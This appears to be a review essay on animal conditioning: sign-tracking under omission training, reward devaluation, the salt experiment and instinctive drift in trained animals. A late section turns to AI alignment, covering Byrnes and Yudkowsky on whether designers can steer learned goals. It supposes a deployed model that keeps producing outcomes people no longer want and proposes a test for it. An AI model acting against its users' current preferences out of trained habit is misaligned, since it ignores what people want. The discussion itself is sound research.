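In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams looked for an explanation by measuring how long each peck held the key down. Under omission training, almost all pecks lasted less than 20 milliseconds. When pigeons had to peck to earn food on standard schedules, their pecks generally lasted two to five times as long. A pigeon's earliest pecks were short under every procedure. Reward affected how often long pecks occurred, but not short ones. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding and that food increases them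 directly, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences.

The two studies are slightly hard to reconcile. If nearly all pecks under omission training are short, and short pecks are unaffected by their consequences, it is unclear why the birds pecked less at the key that cancelled food. Perhaps food sometimes arrived just after a peck at the white key and accidentally strengthened long pecks there. In that case, short pecks should have been about equally common on the two keys, with long pecks accounting for the difference. If short pecks alone showed the same preference for the white key, that would cast serious doubt on the proposal that there are two kinds of peck.

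Another experiment shows how closely the peck is tied to food. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance*, Schwartz (1973) used a lit key to signal either food or an electric shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was due. When different colours signalled the two outcomes, the pigeons pecked before food and so lost it, but did not peck before shock and so received it. A learner guided only by consequences would have pecked before shock and not before food. The birds could peck a key, and the rule linking the peck to the outcome was the same for both colours, but the colours differed in whether they signalled something a pigeon would normally peck.

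### Rats that stop pressing but stay at the lever

Rats also respond to a food signal under omission training. Lewon and Domjan cite work by Atnip in which rats came to press a lever even though pressing cancelled the food. In many later experiments, rats that had already learned to approach a lever pressed it less once pressing lost them food. But the equipment in such experiments usually records only presses, and a rat can sniff, lick or stare at a lever without pressing it.

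Townsend and Smith (2025), in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, filmed the rats to record behaviour that counting lever presses would miss. They gave 40 rats twelve training sessions. In each session, one lever appeared 25 times for ten seconds before a food pellet, and a second lever appeared 25 times without food. Half of the rats then had five sessions of omission training, in which pressing the food lever cancelled the pellet. The others had five sessions of extinction, in which no pellets came. An observer who did not know which group a rat belonged to classified its behaviour second by second on ten trials per session. The categories for behaviour toward the lever ranged from biting and grabbing it, through light touches and sniffs, to only looking at it. Visits to the food cup and all other behaviour had separate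 categories.

Lever presses fell by about the same amount in both groups, but the films showed that rats in extinction spent nearly all of the lever's ten seconds on unrelated behaviour such as grooming, while most rats under omission training still directed at least 80 percent of their scored behaviour at the lever. The omission-trained rats bit and grabbed it less, and sniffed it, looked at it and touched it lightly more.

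These rats kept sign-tracking but got better at doing it without losing food. Sniffing the lever lost them food only if it moved the lever, which took 25 grams of force. Their attention to the lever is therefore good evidence of lasting attraction but much weaker evidence of lasting self-harm. They still pressed the lever sometimes at the end, but pressing didn't reach zero in extinction either. The five sessions also included only 125 trials in which pressing lost them food, far fewer than the 1,000 or more that some pigeons received, so we can't tell from this experiment where pressing would have settled.

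Surprisingly, rats that handled the lever more intensely did not lose more pellets (the correlation was −0.09, indistinguishable from zero), perhaps because an observer would record a bite whether a rat nibbled the lever gently or shook it hard.

Pigeons adjust in a similar way. Behaviorist Book Club's summary, *Topographical variations in behavior during autoshaping, automaintenance, and omission training*, describes how Eldridge and Pear filmed pigeons in 1987 and found that omission training reduced pecks on the key, but the birds still approached it and pecked near it. A low count of key pecks can therefore mean either that the light no longer attracts the bird or that the bird has learned to miss the key.

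### Chicks and the retreating food cup

All these animals had eaten before the experiments. A pigeon has been rewarded for pecking grain thousands of times before it enters the laboratory, and it may peck a signal for grain because that training carries over. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, removed this history by force-feeding chicks from hatching, so that the chicks never approached or pecked food or water for themselves. The researchers then used omission training with a lit key that signalled force-fed food, water or sand. The chicks approached and pecked the key when it signalled food, and made drinking movements at it when it signalled water. A signal for sand had neither effect. Since no chick had ever been rewarded for approaching or pecking food, these responses must have come largely from inherited mechanisms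 for feeding and drinking.

In *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986), Wayne Hershberger set up a different conflict, in which approaching visible food drove it away. Hershberger put hungry chicks in a straight runway with a familiar food cup, and whenever a chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick. If one of these chicks ran 10 centimetres towards the cup, it ended up 10 centimetres farther away, and it could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by approaching, but this took longer than usual.

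Each chick had 100 trials over ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the cup. For half the chicks in each group only the cup moved, and for the other half all of their visible surroundings moved with the cup.

| What moved with the chick | Success when the cup moved half as far | Success when the cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The cup and all visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

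The chicks in the right-hand column mostly chased the cup away. On the last day Hershberger switched the motor off, and they succeeded almost every time (97 to 100 percent), so weakness, fear or lack of appetite had not caused their earlier failures. Where only the cup moved, shiny tape marked the place where chick and cup would meet. Those chicks learned to walk to the tape and turn round to eat, but with more practice they began turning towards the cup too early, which sent it away again, and they succeeded less often.

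One chick, No. 3, learned to cope with moving surroundings and succeeded on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. It shuffled sideways with its head up, as though looking above the cup, and stopped when the tape was straight ahead. If it lowered its head at the wrong moment and saw the cup, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did, so it had learned to avoid looking at the cup rather than to resist approaching it.

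Lesaint and colleagues list these chicks among the failures that researchers attribute to a clash between classical and operant conditioning. Hershberger instead argued that a chick chooses what to approach but not how to move its legs, which an automatic process adjusts to make the target loom larger. In the reversed runway, every adjustment had the opposite effect. On this view, the way chicks control their approach could explain the failure without any learned expectation of food. The chicks were also less than a week old when testing began and had done little walking. Their failure shows how hard it can be to reverse an approach to visible food, but it isn't direct evidence about signals.

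### How often the costly response survives

Researchers disagree about how large the effect is in pigeons. Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, found that omission training nearly eliminated pecking under every condition they tried. Pecking fell to an average of 1.3 responses a minute, and they estimated that it would settle close to the rate of untrained birds. If that average counts only the time when the key was lit, a six-second light would draw about one peck every eight presentations, whereas Schwartz's pigeons pecked on about half of trials or more.

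The most obvious difference between the procedures can't explain the whole gap. In the 1969 study a peck turned off the light, whereas Sanabria and colleagues left it on for a fixed time. But two of Schwartz's birds also had a light that stayed on for a fixed time, and they pecked most. Their light stayed on during feeding, however, which may have made it a stronger signal. Training history may also explain some of the gap, because many of the birds in the 2006 study went through several phases in which the rule for pecking changed.

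Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons themselves differed, with the 1969 birds mainly sign-trackers, apart from P19, and the 2006 birds mainly goal-trackers. This is plausible, because rats from different suppliers do differ in this way. But Lesaint and colleagues chose their model's settings by hand to match each laboratory's results, so the match is not independent evidence. A proper test would classify pigeons during ordinary autoshaping and then measure whether the sign-trackers lost more food under omission training.

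Results also vary between species. Omission training strongly reduced lever contact in guinea pigs, according to an abstract that Behaviorist Book Club reproduces. Lesaint and colleagues cite persistent responding in rats and rabbits, though in the films of rats the result depends heavily on which movements count as a response. Pigeons are the clearest case of animals that keep responding even when they lose food by it. When a brief light preceded the grain and the penalty applied from the start, most pigeons in the 1969 and 1972 experiments lost between a tenth and two-thirds of their food. An occasional bird did learn to stop, and the others readily switched to a harmless key that signalled food equally well.

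## What happens to learned behaviour when the reward changes value

Omission training changes what an animal gets for responding. An experimenter can instead change how much the animal wants the food, for example by making the animal ill after a meal, and then present the cue again. The animal's response shows whether it acts on a value it stored earlier or on what it now expects the food to be worth.

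Psychologists call this method devaluation. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an early example from 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, then fell ill several times after eating the pellets. When they could press the lever again, they pressed it less than rats that had fallen ill at other times. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not learn from pressing that the lever now brought something unpleasant. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought pellets and that pellets preceded illness.

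### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, distinguish two ways of learning about reward. A model-free learner keeps an estimate of how good each situation or action has turned out to be, typically updated by the temporal-difference rule. The estimate is a number, with no record of whether the reward was sugar, water or warmth. A model-based learner learns which events follow which, predicts the outcome, and works out what that outcome would be worth now.

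Suppose a lever has signalled sugar water worth 1 so often that the lever's stored value is also 1. The rat then falls ill after drinking sugar water in another cage, so sugar water is now worth −1 to it. When the lever next appears, a model-free learner still values it at 1, because nothing has corrected the stored value. If sugar water keeps following the lever and the learning rate is 0.2, that value falls to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and −0.18 over four trials. A model-based learner values the lever at −1 from the first trial.

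So a model-free learner does adjust, but only after it experiences the new outcome. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* makes this point against researchers who equate model-free learning with fixed habit. This is also why experimenters test without food and focus on the first few trials.

In these terms, Heck and colleagues favour an account in which sign-trackers are mainly model-free learners and goal-trackers are mainly model-based ones. Schad, Smolka and colleagues (2020) used eye-tracking and brain imaging and report such a division in 129 men. If rats divide the same way, devaluing the food should immediately reduce goal-trackers' visits to the food cup but leave sign-trackers' approach to the lever unchanged.

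### Sign-tracking after the food has become unpleasant

*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola, 2015) tested this prediction on 48 rats. After 7 or 15 sessions in which a lever came before sugar water, half the rats drank sugar water in their home cages and immediately received an injection that made them ill. The others got the same drink and injection, but on separate days from each other. The lever then appeared 20 times with no sugar water.

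The rats with the new aversion pressed the lever more than they had in training and tended to visit the cup less. Nearly all of this change came from rats that had mostly gone to the cup in training. Those that had handled the lever more changed little. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the extra lever pressing may have been compensatory. This is plausible, since a rat that stays away from the cup has more time for the lever.

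The result is weaker evidence about sign-trackers than the paper's title implies. Morrison and colleagues divided the rats at the median score, which was −0.466 on the index that runs from −1 to +1. Few if any of their "sign-trackers" reached the 0.5 that other laboratories require. But the pattern has appeared again in *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like*, which reports that devaluing sugar pellets reduced goal-tracking in adult rats and left sign-tracking unchanged.

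A related experiment suggests that the difference lies partly in the animal and not only in the response. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, Nasser and colleagues taught rats that a light signalled food, then paired the food with illness. Afterwards, some rats visited the food cup less when the light came on, and others did not. When the researchers later trained all the rats with a lever, those that had not adjusted tended to become sign-trackers. These rats had learned to associate the light with food and the food with illness as well as the others had, but they did not combine the two associations.

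Amaya, Stott and Smith, in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, offer a simpler explanation for why sign-tracking sometimes persists after the reward is devalued. The rats in such cases usually fell ill in one place and encountered the lever in another, and their aversion may not have carried over. In the paper's first experiment, rats that had begun to refuse pellets in a transport box ate more of them again back in the test chamber. After further illness in the chamber, they refused the pellets there too, and their lever pressing fell sharply. In a second experiment, the injections that caused illness had less effect when given without pellets, so dislike of the chamber alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

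Amaya and colleagues then compared the two places. Ten rats fell ill after eating pellets in the test chamber, and ten after eating them elsewhere. This was repeated until every rat refused the food. Lever pressing fell in the first group and hardly changed in the second. When pellets followed the lever again, the second group ate well over half of them, so for these rats the food had not really lost its value in the chamber. But the first group needed six or seven bouts of illness before refusing the food and the second only three, so the first group's aversion may have lasted longer for that reason alone.

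Amaya and colleagues describe 2018 experiments in which Derman and colleagues also paired food with illness five times in the test chamber. In one experiment, sign-tracking fell by about 75 percent. Where the food is devalued can also matter for ordinary lever pressing. According to *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, rats still ate less of a food five hours after eating their fill of it. But they worked for it as hard as before unless they had eaten in the chamber where they worked.

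But poor transfer can't be the whole explanation. Morrison and colleagues made their rats ill only once, in the home cage, and this still reduced goal-tracking in rats inclined to it, so some of the aversion must have carried over to the chamber. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* reports that four or five bouts of illness in the chamber greatly reduced both responses, and argues that sign-tracking may still be harder to change than goal-tracking. Derman's experiments can't settle this, because they included no goal-trackers for comparison.

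Sign-tracking probably depends partly on what the animal expects the food to be worth, though less than goal-tracking does. A learner with only stored values would not have slowed down before experiencing the lever and the bad food together. This conclusion need not conflict with the evidence that sign-tracking depends on dopamine. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum argue in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* that dopamine neurons use both inferred and stored values.

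### The salt experiment

The salt experiment that Heck and colleagues review is the strongest evidence that stored values don't fully explain attraction to a cue. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) made a bad outcome desirable instead of spoiling a good reward. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. One lever, together with a sound, signalled a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing.

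The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected them with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. None of the rats had ever been short of salt before. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid.

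When the salt lever first appeared in the test, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and afterwards they all stayed within 8 centimetres of it. Until then, they had only ever found the salt water disgusting. The sugar lever was as attractive as before and the third lever still drew almost no interest, so the drugs had not simply made the rats more active or more attracted to levers in general. After five days with free access to salt, most of the attraction had gone, although the rats had not tasted the intense solution since the day of the test.

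Earlier screening had identified some rats as sign-trackers and others as goal-trackers, and the reversal was equally strong in both groups. This is some evidence against the view that sign-trackers in particular depend on stored values, although the experiment had no food cup for a goal-tracker to visit. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made the rats more readily attracted to another lever.

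Stored values can't explain the reversal, and Dayan and Berridge point out that an ordinary model-based learner wouldn't have produced it either. It could predict the salty taste, but all its memories of that taste were unpleasant. They conclude that classical conditioning has its own model-based form, in which the cue calls up the expected taste and the body's current state gives that taste a value, even a value the animal has never experienced.

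Robinson and Berridge express the change with a formula from earlier work. In simplified form, the cue's momentary value is r + log κ, where r is the value the animal learned and κ represents its present bodily state. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −2 and the need for salt raises κ to 20, the value becomes about +1, using natural logarithms. Multiplying r by κ would not work, because a negative value times a positive number stays negative. The increase in κ must also apply only to cues for salt, since the sugar lever did not become more attractive. A stored value alone doesn't identify those cues, so the rat must have learned which outcome each lever signalled.

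*A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) shows that multiplying value by need can work if the animal values different features of the outcome separately. For example, strong salt water scores 1 for relieving salt shortage, weighted by the need for salt, and −1 for the danger of too much salt, with a fixed weight of 2. Its total is 1 − 2 = −1 when the need is 1, and 3 − 2 = +1 when the need rises to 3. Milder salt water scores 0.5 for relief and 0 for danger, so its total at the higher need is 1.5. The strong solution therefore becomes attractive but remains the second choice, which agrees with earlier observations of salt-deprived rats.

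### Thirsty rats and sugar water

Rats do not always adjust so readily to a new need. In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, though only the lever had ever given them a drink. Other rats had drunk free sugar water while thirsty before they learned to press, and these rats strongly preferred the lever. Dickinson and Dawson called this incentive learning. An animal has to learn from experience how good an outcome is in a given state before that state affects how hard it works for the outcome.

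In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on lever pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when less hungry.

Balleine and colleagues showed that the effect of devaluing a reward depends on how close an action is to that reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, either pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse, and in a final session rewarded the sequence with sugar water. Immediately afterwards, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the taste. In a test the next day without reward, the rats injected immediately performed the second action much less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, letting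 rats taste the sugar water again after the illness reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second.

Robert Rescorla found that a single bout of illness could reduce lever pressing even if the rats did not taste the food again, which seemed to contradict Dickinson and Balleine. Balleine and colleagues note that their own earlier rats had to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing, whereas in Rescorla's apparatus the press was the last action before the food. This difference largely resolves the disagreement.

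### Why salt and thirst have different effects

Dayan and Berridge attribute the contrast to the kind of learning involved. The body's state can directly change a cue's value, while an animal planning an action may have to rely on remembered experience of the outcome. Balleine and colleagues similarly attribute the rapid change in the last action of a sequence to a Pavlovian process. The boundary is not sharp, though. Robinson and Berridge cite work in which salt shortage immediately increased pressing on a lever that had been paired with salt.

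Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a different explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part with innate circuits, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part sends the innate part an overall estimate of how well things are going, much like a critic's value function, and many narrower predictions, such as that a salty taste is coming. The salt lever produced the same prediction of salt before and after the injections, but the innate circuits that monitor the body's need for salt responded to it differently afterwards.

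On this account, Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats failed to adjust because the lever was too far from the drink. A rat had to press the lever, walk to the tray and open a flap before drinking. Byrnes proposes that the narrower predictions begin only a few seconds or steps before the reward, while the overall estimate begins much earlier. At the lever, the rat could therefore use only the overall estimate, which it had learned while hungry.

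Byrnes illustrates this with a story that Dickinson tells about himself. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set out to find more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls.

Both explanations fit the experiment with two actions. Putting several seconds between the lever and the salt water could help tell them apart. If Byrnes is right, the lever should then attract salt-deprived rats much less, though the experimenters would have to check that the rats had still learned what it signalled.

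In a comment on his earlier essay *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes also offers a guess about why the rats nibbled a lever that gave no salt. In nature, a rat that suddenly expects something good has usually brought it about by what it is doing, so innate circuits push it to continue vigorously with whatever it has in mind. It therefore goes to the lever or the cup, depending on which it is thinking about. This could explain why rats differ, but it doesn't explain why pigeons make drinking movements at a signal for water and feeding movements at a signal for grain.

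### Goals, designers and trained policies

Byrnes points out that the genome can't contain a description of a metal lever, yet it gave the rats in the salt experiment circuits that made the lever attractive when they were short of salt. He hopes that programmers could do something similar by building a general learning algorithm and surrounding it with hand-written circuits that steer which goals it learns. The simplest version would reward whatever the programmer wants done. Byrnes expects that to be unreliable and is looking for more elaborate versions that would work better.

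The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, in a comment on the essay, that evolution had not installed its own goal in the rat. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it produced an animal with many complicated mechanisms and no concept of reproductive success. Byrnes replied that he was comparing programmers with the genome, which builds the innate circuits, and not with evolution. He accepts Yudkowsky's view for systems that training shapes as a whole, as evolution shaped the whole rat. Today's language models are much closer to that case, so Byrnes's proposal applies mainly to a kind of AI that nobody has yet built.

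A trained language model also differs from the rats when its reward changes. A model-free rat would begin to adjust the first time it met the spoiled food after the lever. Developers usually stop adjusting a language model's parameters before they release it, and the released model receives no reward. It then gives each possible response to the same input the same probability as before, whatever has happened to the reward since. If raters favoured long answers during training and people later came to prefer short ones, the model would go on writing long answers until someone retrained it or told it to write short ones.

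When someone tells a language model that their preference has changed, that request becomes part of the model's input. A model that has learned to predict what people want can then act on the new preference immediately, with no further reward. In this respect it can behave like a model-based learner even if developers trained it with a policy-gradient method, which is model-free. The training algorithm alone therefore doesn't determine how the system will respond when an outcome loses its value.

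An experimenter could adapt the devaluation test to find out. Early in a long conversation, the experimenter would tell the model that people no longer want some outcome that used to earn reward, and later give it a task in which it had usually produced that outcome. If the model still produced it, it might be acting out of habit, or it might have failed to connect the earlier message with the task, like the rats that refused pellets in one box and ate them in another. Asking the model during the task whether people still want the outcome would help distinguish these two explanations.

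## Trained animals that revert to instinctive behaviour

Omission training and devaluation are laboratory tests in which an experimenter deliberately makes a learned response counterproductive or pointless. Keller and Marian Breland came across counterproductive behaviour by accident, in animals they trained for a living. Both had been graduate students of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who did most to develop the study of operant conditioning. In 1947, according to the animal-training publisher CattleDog Publishing, they opened a company, Animal Behavior Enterprises, to apply what they had learned in the laboratory. Its animals performed at zoos, department stores, fairs and tourist attractions, and in television commercials.

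By 1961 the Brelands had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes the training failures that they named instinctive drift. The animals slipped into behaviour that their species use to find or prepare food, even when this delayed or lost the reward.

### The Brelands' five cases

Trainers wanted a raccoon to put money in a piggy bank. It quickly learned to pick up a coin for food. When it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. The trainers then required two coins for each reward, and the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing brought no food, yet it got worse with time, and the trainers gave up on the piggy bank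 display.

Pigs carried large wooden coins several feet to a bank, usually four or five coins for each reward. At first they worked fast and neatly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig slowed down, because on the way to the bank it would drop the coin, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. In the end a pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins about 6 feet, and no longer earned enough food for the day.

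One group of chickens worked a kind of vending machine. The chicken pulled a loop to send a plastic capsule with a toy inside rolling down a slide, then pecked the capsule once or twice to knock it out to the customer and earn food. About 20 percent of the chickens failed at this. They grabbed capsules, dragged them back into the cage and hammered them on the floor, and some did so with more than half of their capsules. In early training, when the trainer placed the capsules on the slide by hand, the birds had pecked them off without trouble. The grabbing almost always began only once the capsules rolled. The Brelands write that most chickens started grabbing at that point, so presumably many did it occasionally and still learned the task.

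Another chicken was trained to play baseball. It pulled a loop to swing a small bat, and if the ball reached the back fence, food arrived at the far end of the cage. The cage had always kept the birds away from the ball. When the trainers removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction, although chasing it never brought food. The trainers had to put the cage back.

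The dancing chicken act began as an attempt to train chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half the chickens scratched at the platform instead of standing still, and they scratched more persistently the longer they had to wait. About a quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots. The trainers turned the scratching into an act in which the chicken started a tune and then "danced" to it for 15 seconds. A bird might make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour working day.

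### How strong the evidence is

The Brelands were troubled that the unwanted behaviour grew with training, that it made the animals get food later or not at all, and that in the pigs it persisted when the trainers made the animals much hungrier. Few of the cases have all three features. The dancing chicken wasted effort but lost no food, because the timer ran for as long as the chicken stood on the platform.

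In several cases, a change in the task triggered the behaviour. The chickens began grabbing the capsules when the capsules started to roll, and chasing the ball when the cage was removed. The raccoon's trouble started when the box was introduced and became much worse when a second coin was added. The pigs fit the definition of instinctive drift best, because they are the clearest case of a decline while the task stayed the same. The raccoon is the next best fit, because its rubbing kept getting worse after the last change.

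The Brelands' conclusion that hunger intensifies the rooting also rests on limited evidence. Their test with hungrier pigs ruled out their first suspicion, that the pigs dawdled because they were not hungry enough. But the rooting was already getting worse every day, and they describe no comparison pigs whose hunger stayed the same.

The Brelands picked their examples "more or less at random" from a large number of failures and give rates only for the chickens, so the number of pigs or raccoons that learned similar tasks without trouble is unknown. Among the other failures they list, porpoises and whales swallowed the balls and inner tubes they had learned to handle, which resembles the main cases, but rabbits that refused to go to the feeder may simply have been frightened of it. Still, the effects were large, recurred in successive animals, and went against both the trainers' theory and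 their commercial interests. The cases are good evidence that food-related behaviour can displace trained behaviour in some animals even when it delays or prevents reward, but poor evidence about how often this happens or why.

The Brelands called the cases "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". They blamed three unstated assumptions in psychology: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species don't matter, and that any response is about equally easy to attach to any stimulus. Many psychologists in Skinner's tradition concluded that the Brelands were abandoning operant conditioning. Marian Breland Bailey rejected this reading in a 2001 interview with CattleDog Publishing, saying they had only meant that people needed to look at other animals and see what those animals do. She recalled that Skinner had also taken the article as an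 abandonment at first, but that they had made up with him.

The article supports her account, though its tone makes the misreading understandable. The Brelands wrote in it that they did not mean to disparage conditioning techniques, and their company, which trained more than 15,000 animals over 47 years, went on using them. The Brelands objected to a theory that left out what each species brings to its training.

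### Accidental reinforcement

Skinner's followers already had an explanation for useless behaviour. In 1948 Skinner gave hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they did, and nearly every bird developed a repeated movement. He thought the food had accidentally rewarded whatever each bird was doing when it arrived, and he called such behaviour superstitious. The Brelands accepted that this might explain the dancing chicken.

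Even for the dancing chicken, chance reinforcement is an incomplete explanation. If chance picked the movement, different birds should settle on different ones, but more than half of these birds scratched. Chickens may scratch so often around food that they would usually be doing it when the feeder operated, but this explanation already relies on instinct to supply the behaviour.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded what each bird did from second to second. Four pigeons received free food 64 times per session, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Just after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or walked about, and these activities differed from bird to bird. As the next delivery approached, each bird settled into a single activity and kept it up until the food came.

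The way this pecking developed is hard to reconcile with Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, and they were usually doing this when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened the habit, but it stopped abruptly and the birds pecked at the wall around the feeder instead. One bird made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in earlier sessions. Once the birds had begun to peck, none of them switched to another activity before food arrived in the 45 to 140 sessions that followed.

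Staddon and Simmelhag also trained four pigeons, two of them from the first group, on a schedule where the bird had to peck a key to get food. The general pattern of behaviour between deliveries was much the same. The requirement seemed mainly to determine where the birds pecked, and had little effect on how much they pecked or what the pecks looked like.

They also argued by analogy. If someone bred white mice for 20 generations without selecting for colour, it would be absurd to credit the whiteness of the last generation to "accidental selection". They thought it equally absurd to credit behaviour to accidental reinforcement when nothing links the behaviour to food. The analogy works only because the mice were all white to begin with. In a small population of mixed colours, chance alone can make one colour universal, and it might similarly make one of a pigeon's many movements dominant.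 The birds that stopped putting their heads in the feeder are much better evidence, even though there were only three of them.

In a later study, *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) fed pigeons at fixed times and saw the birds approach the feeder wall, step from side to side in front of it, scratch with their feet and bump it with their breasts. Arnet's biography *William Timberlake* explains that these findings broadly agreed with Staddon and Simmelhag's rather than Skinner's, except that free food brought out a whole set of feeding behaviours, not just pecking.

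Accidental reinforcement explains the pigs' behaviour even less well. A pig that roots a coin before banking it does eventually get food, which might strengthen the rooting a little. But a pig that carries the coin straight to the bank gets food much sooner, so reinforcement favours carrying over rooting on every trip. The baseball chickens are harder still to explain this way, because food had never followed a chase.

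### The coin as a signal for food

A pig that has learned its task sees a coin before every meal. It may therefore come to treat the coin as if it were food, as pigeons seem to treat a lit key. Psychologists call this explanation stimulus substitution.

The explanation accounts for the good performance before the decline. Staddon and Simmelhag point out that the coin can't predict food until the animal has learned to earn food with it. In temporal-difference learning, the coin's value starts at zero and rises only as the pig succeeds. The trained response therefore pairs the coin with food, and that pairing later disrupts the response.

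It may also explain why the pigs declined so far. Under omission training, a pigeon's pecking limits itself, because each lost meal makes the light a less reliable signal of food. A similar limit should apply when a chicken drags a capsule into its cage, since that brings no food either. But when a pig roots a coin for two minutes, the coin still ends up in the bank and food still follows. Rooting weakens the coin as a signal only by delaying the food, so it limits itself less than pecking does.

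The evidence for such a limit in pigeons is mixed. Staddon and Simmelhag expected pecking to die out altogether if a peck cancelled the food but left the light on. Later results from Schwartz and from Sanabria and colleagues conflict on whether this happens.

A further difficulty is that the drift was slow. Most pigeons in the original autoshaping experiment pecked the lit key within 40 trials, while the pigs took weeks or months to drift, and coins must have preceded many meals by then. One possible reason is that only the last of the four or five coins came immediately before food. The earlier coins came well before it, so their value would have grown slowly and stayed lower. If so, a pig should have rooted the last coin of each set the most. The Brelands don't record which coins their pigs rooted, but a trainer could test this by filming a pig at the same task.

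Stimulus substitution also wrongly predicts the form of some responses. Staddon and Simmelhag note that it fits the baseball chickens, which pecked the ball as they would peck grain. It does not fit the dancing chicken's scratching, because chickens scratch the ground to uncover food and never scratch the food itself, which they peck.

### Rats that chew their tokens

The Brelands' cases can't show which of these explanations is right, because the trainers never varied one thing at a time. Robert Boakes and colleagues did that with rats in 1978. Behaviorist Book Club's *A study of misbehavior* reproduces their abstract. The rats learned to obtain ball bearings and drop them down a hole to earn food or water. Many were slow to let go of the balls and often tried to chew them first, as the Brelands would have expected.

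Boakes and colleagues then measured how long the rats took to deliver the balls under different conditions. In four experiments with the same rats, delivery tended to take longer when the balls earned food than when they earned water. It also took longer when nylon balls replaced the metal ones. Varying how long the rats had gone without food or water, or how much they received just before the session, had no detectable effect on delivery time, though both changes affected other measures of performance. A final experiment gave similar results with new, untrained rats, which had no habits to carry over from earlier experiments.

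The rats held on to the balls longer when working for food than for water, which counts against the simplest alternative, that rats are just clumsy with balls or reluctant to part with them. They had to do the same thing with the same balls for both rewards, so clumsiness or a general reluctance should have slowed them equally. Something about expecting food caused the delay. This probably wasn't because they wanted one reward more than the other, since changing their hunger and thirst did not change their delivery times.

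Pairing the balls with a reward doesn't fully explain the behaviour either, because the rats kept nylon balls longer than steel ones even though the task and the reward were the same. A likely reason is that rats can bite into nylon but not steel, though nylon balls might also differ in some other way, such as being easier to carry.

Boakes and colleagues concluded that two relationships compete for control of the animal's behaviour. The ball predicts food, which encourages the rat to chew the ball, and dropping the ball produces food, which encourages the rat to drop it. This is also consistent with hunger having no effect on delivery time, since hunger might strengthen both tendencies by similar amounts. By the same reasoning, hunger wouldn't have stopped the Brelands' pigs from reverting to instinctive behaviour, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the problem worse.

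The rats reproduced part of what the Brelands saw, handling the token as if it were food and so delaying their reward. Comparing food with water or nylon with metal doesn't test the most striking feature of the pigs' behaviour, which is that they did the task well for weeks before they began to fail. Boakes and colleagues also left open why earlier researchers who trained animals with tokens had not reported anything similar.

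### Behaviour systems

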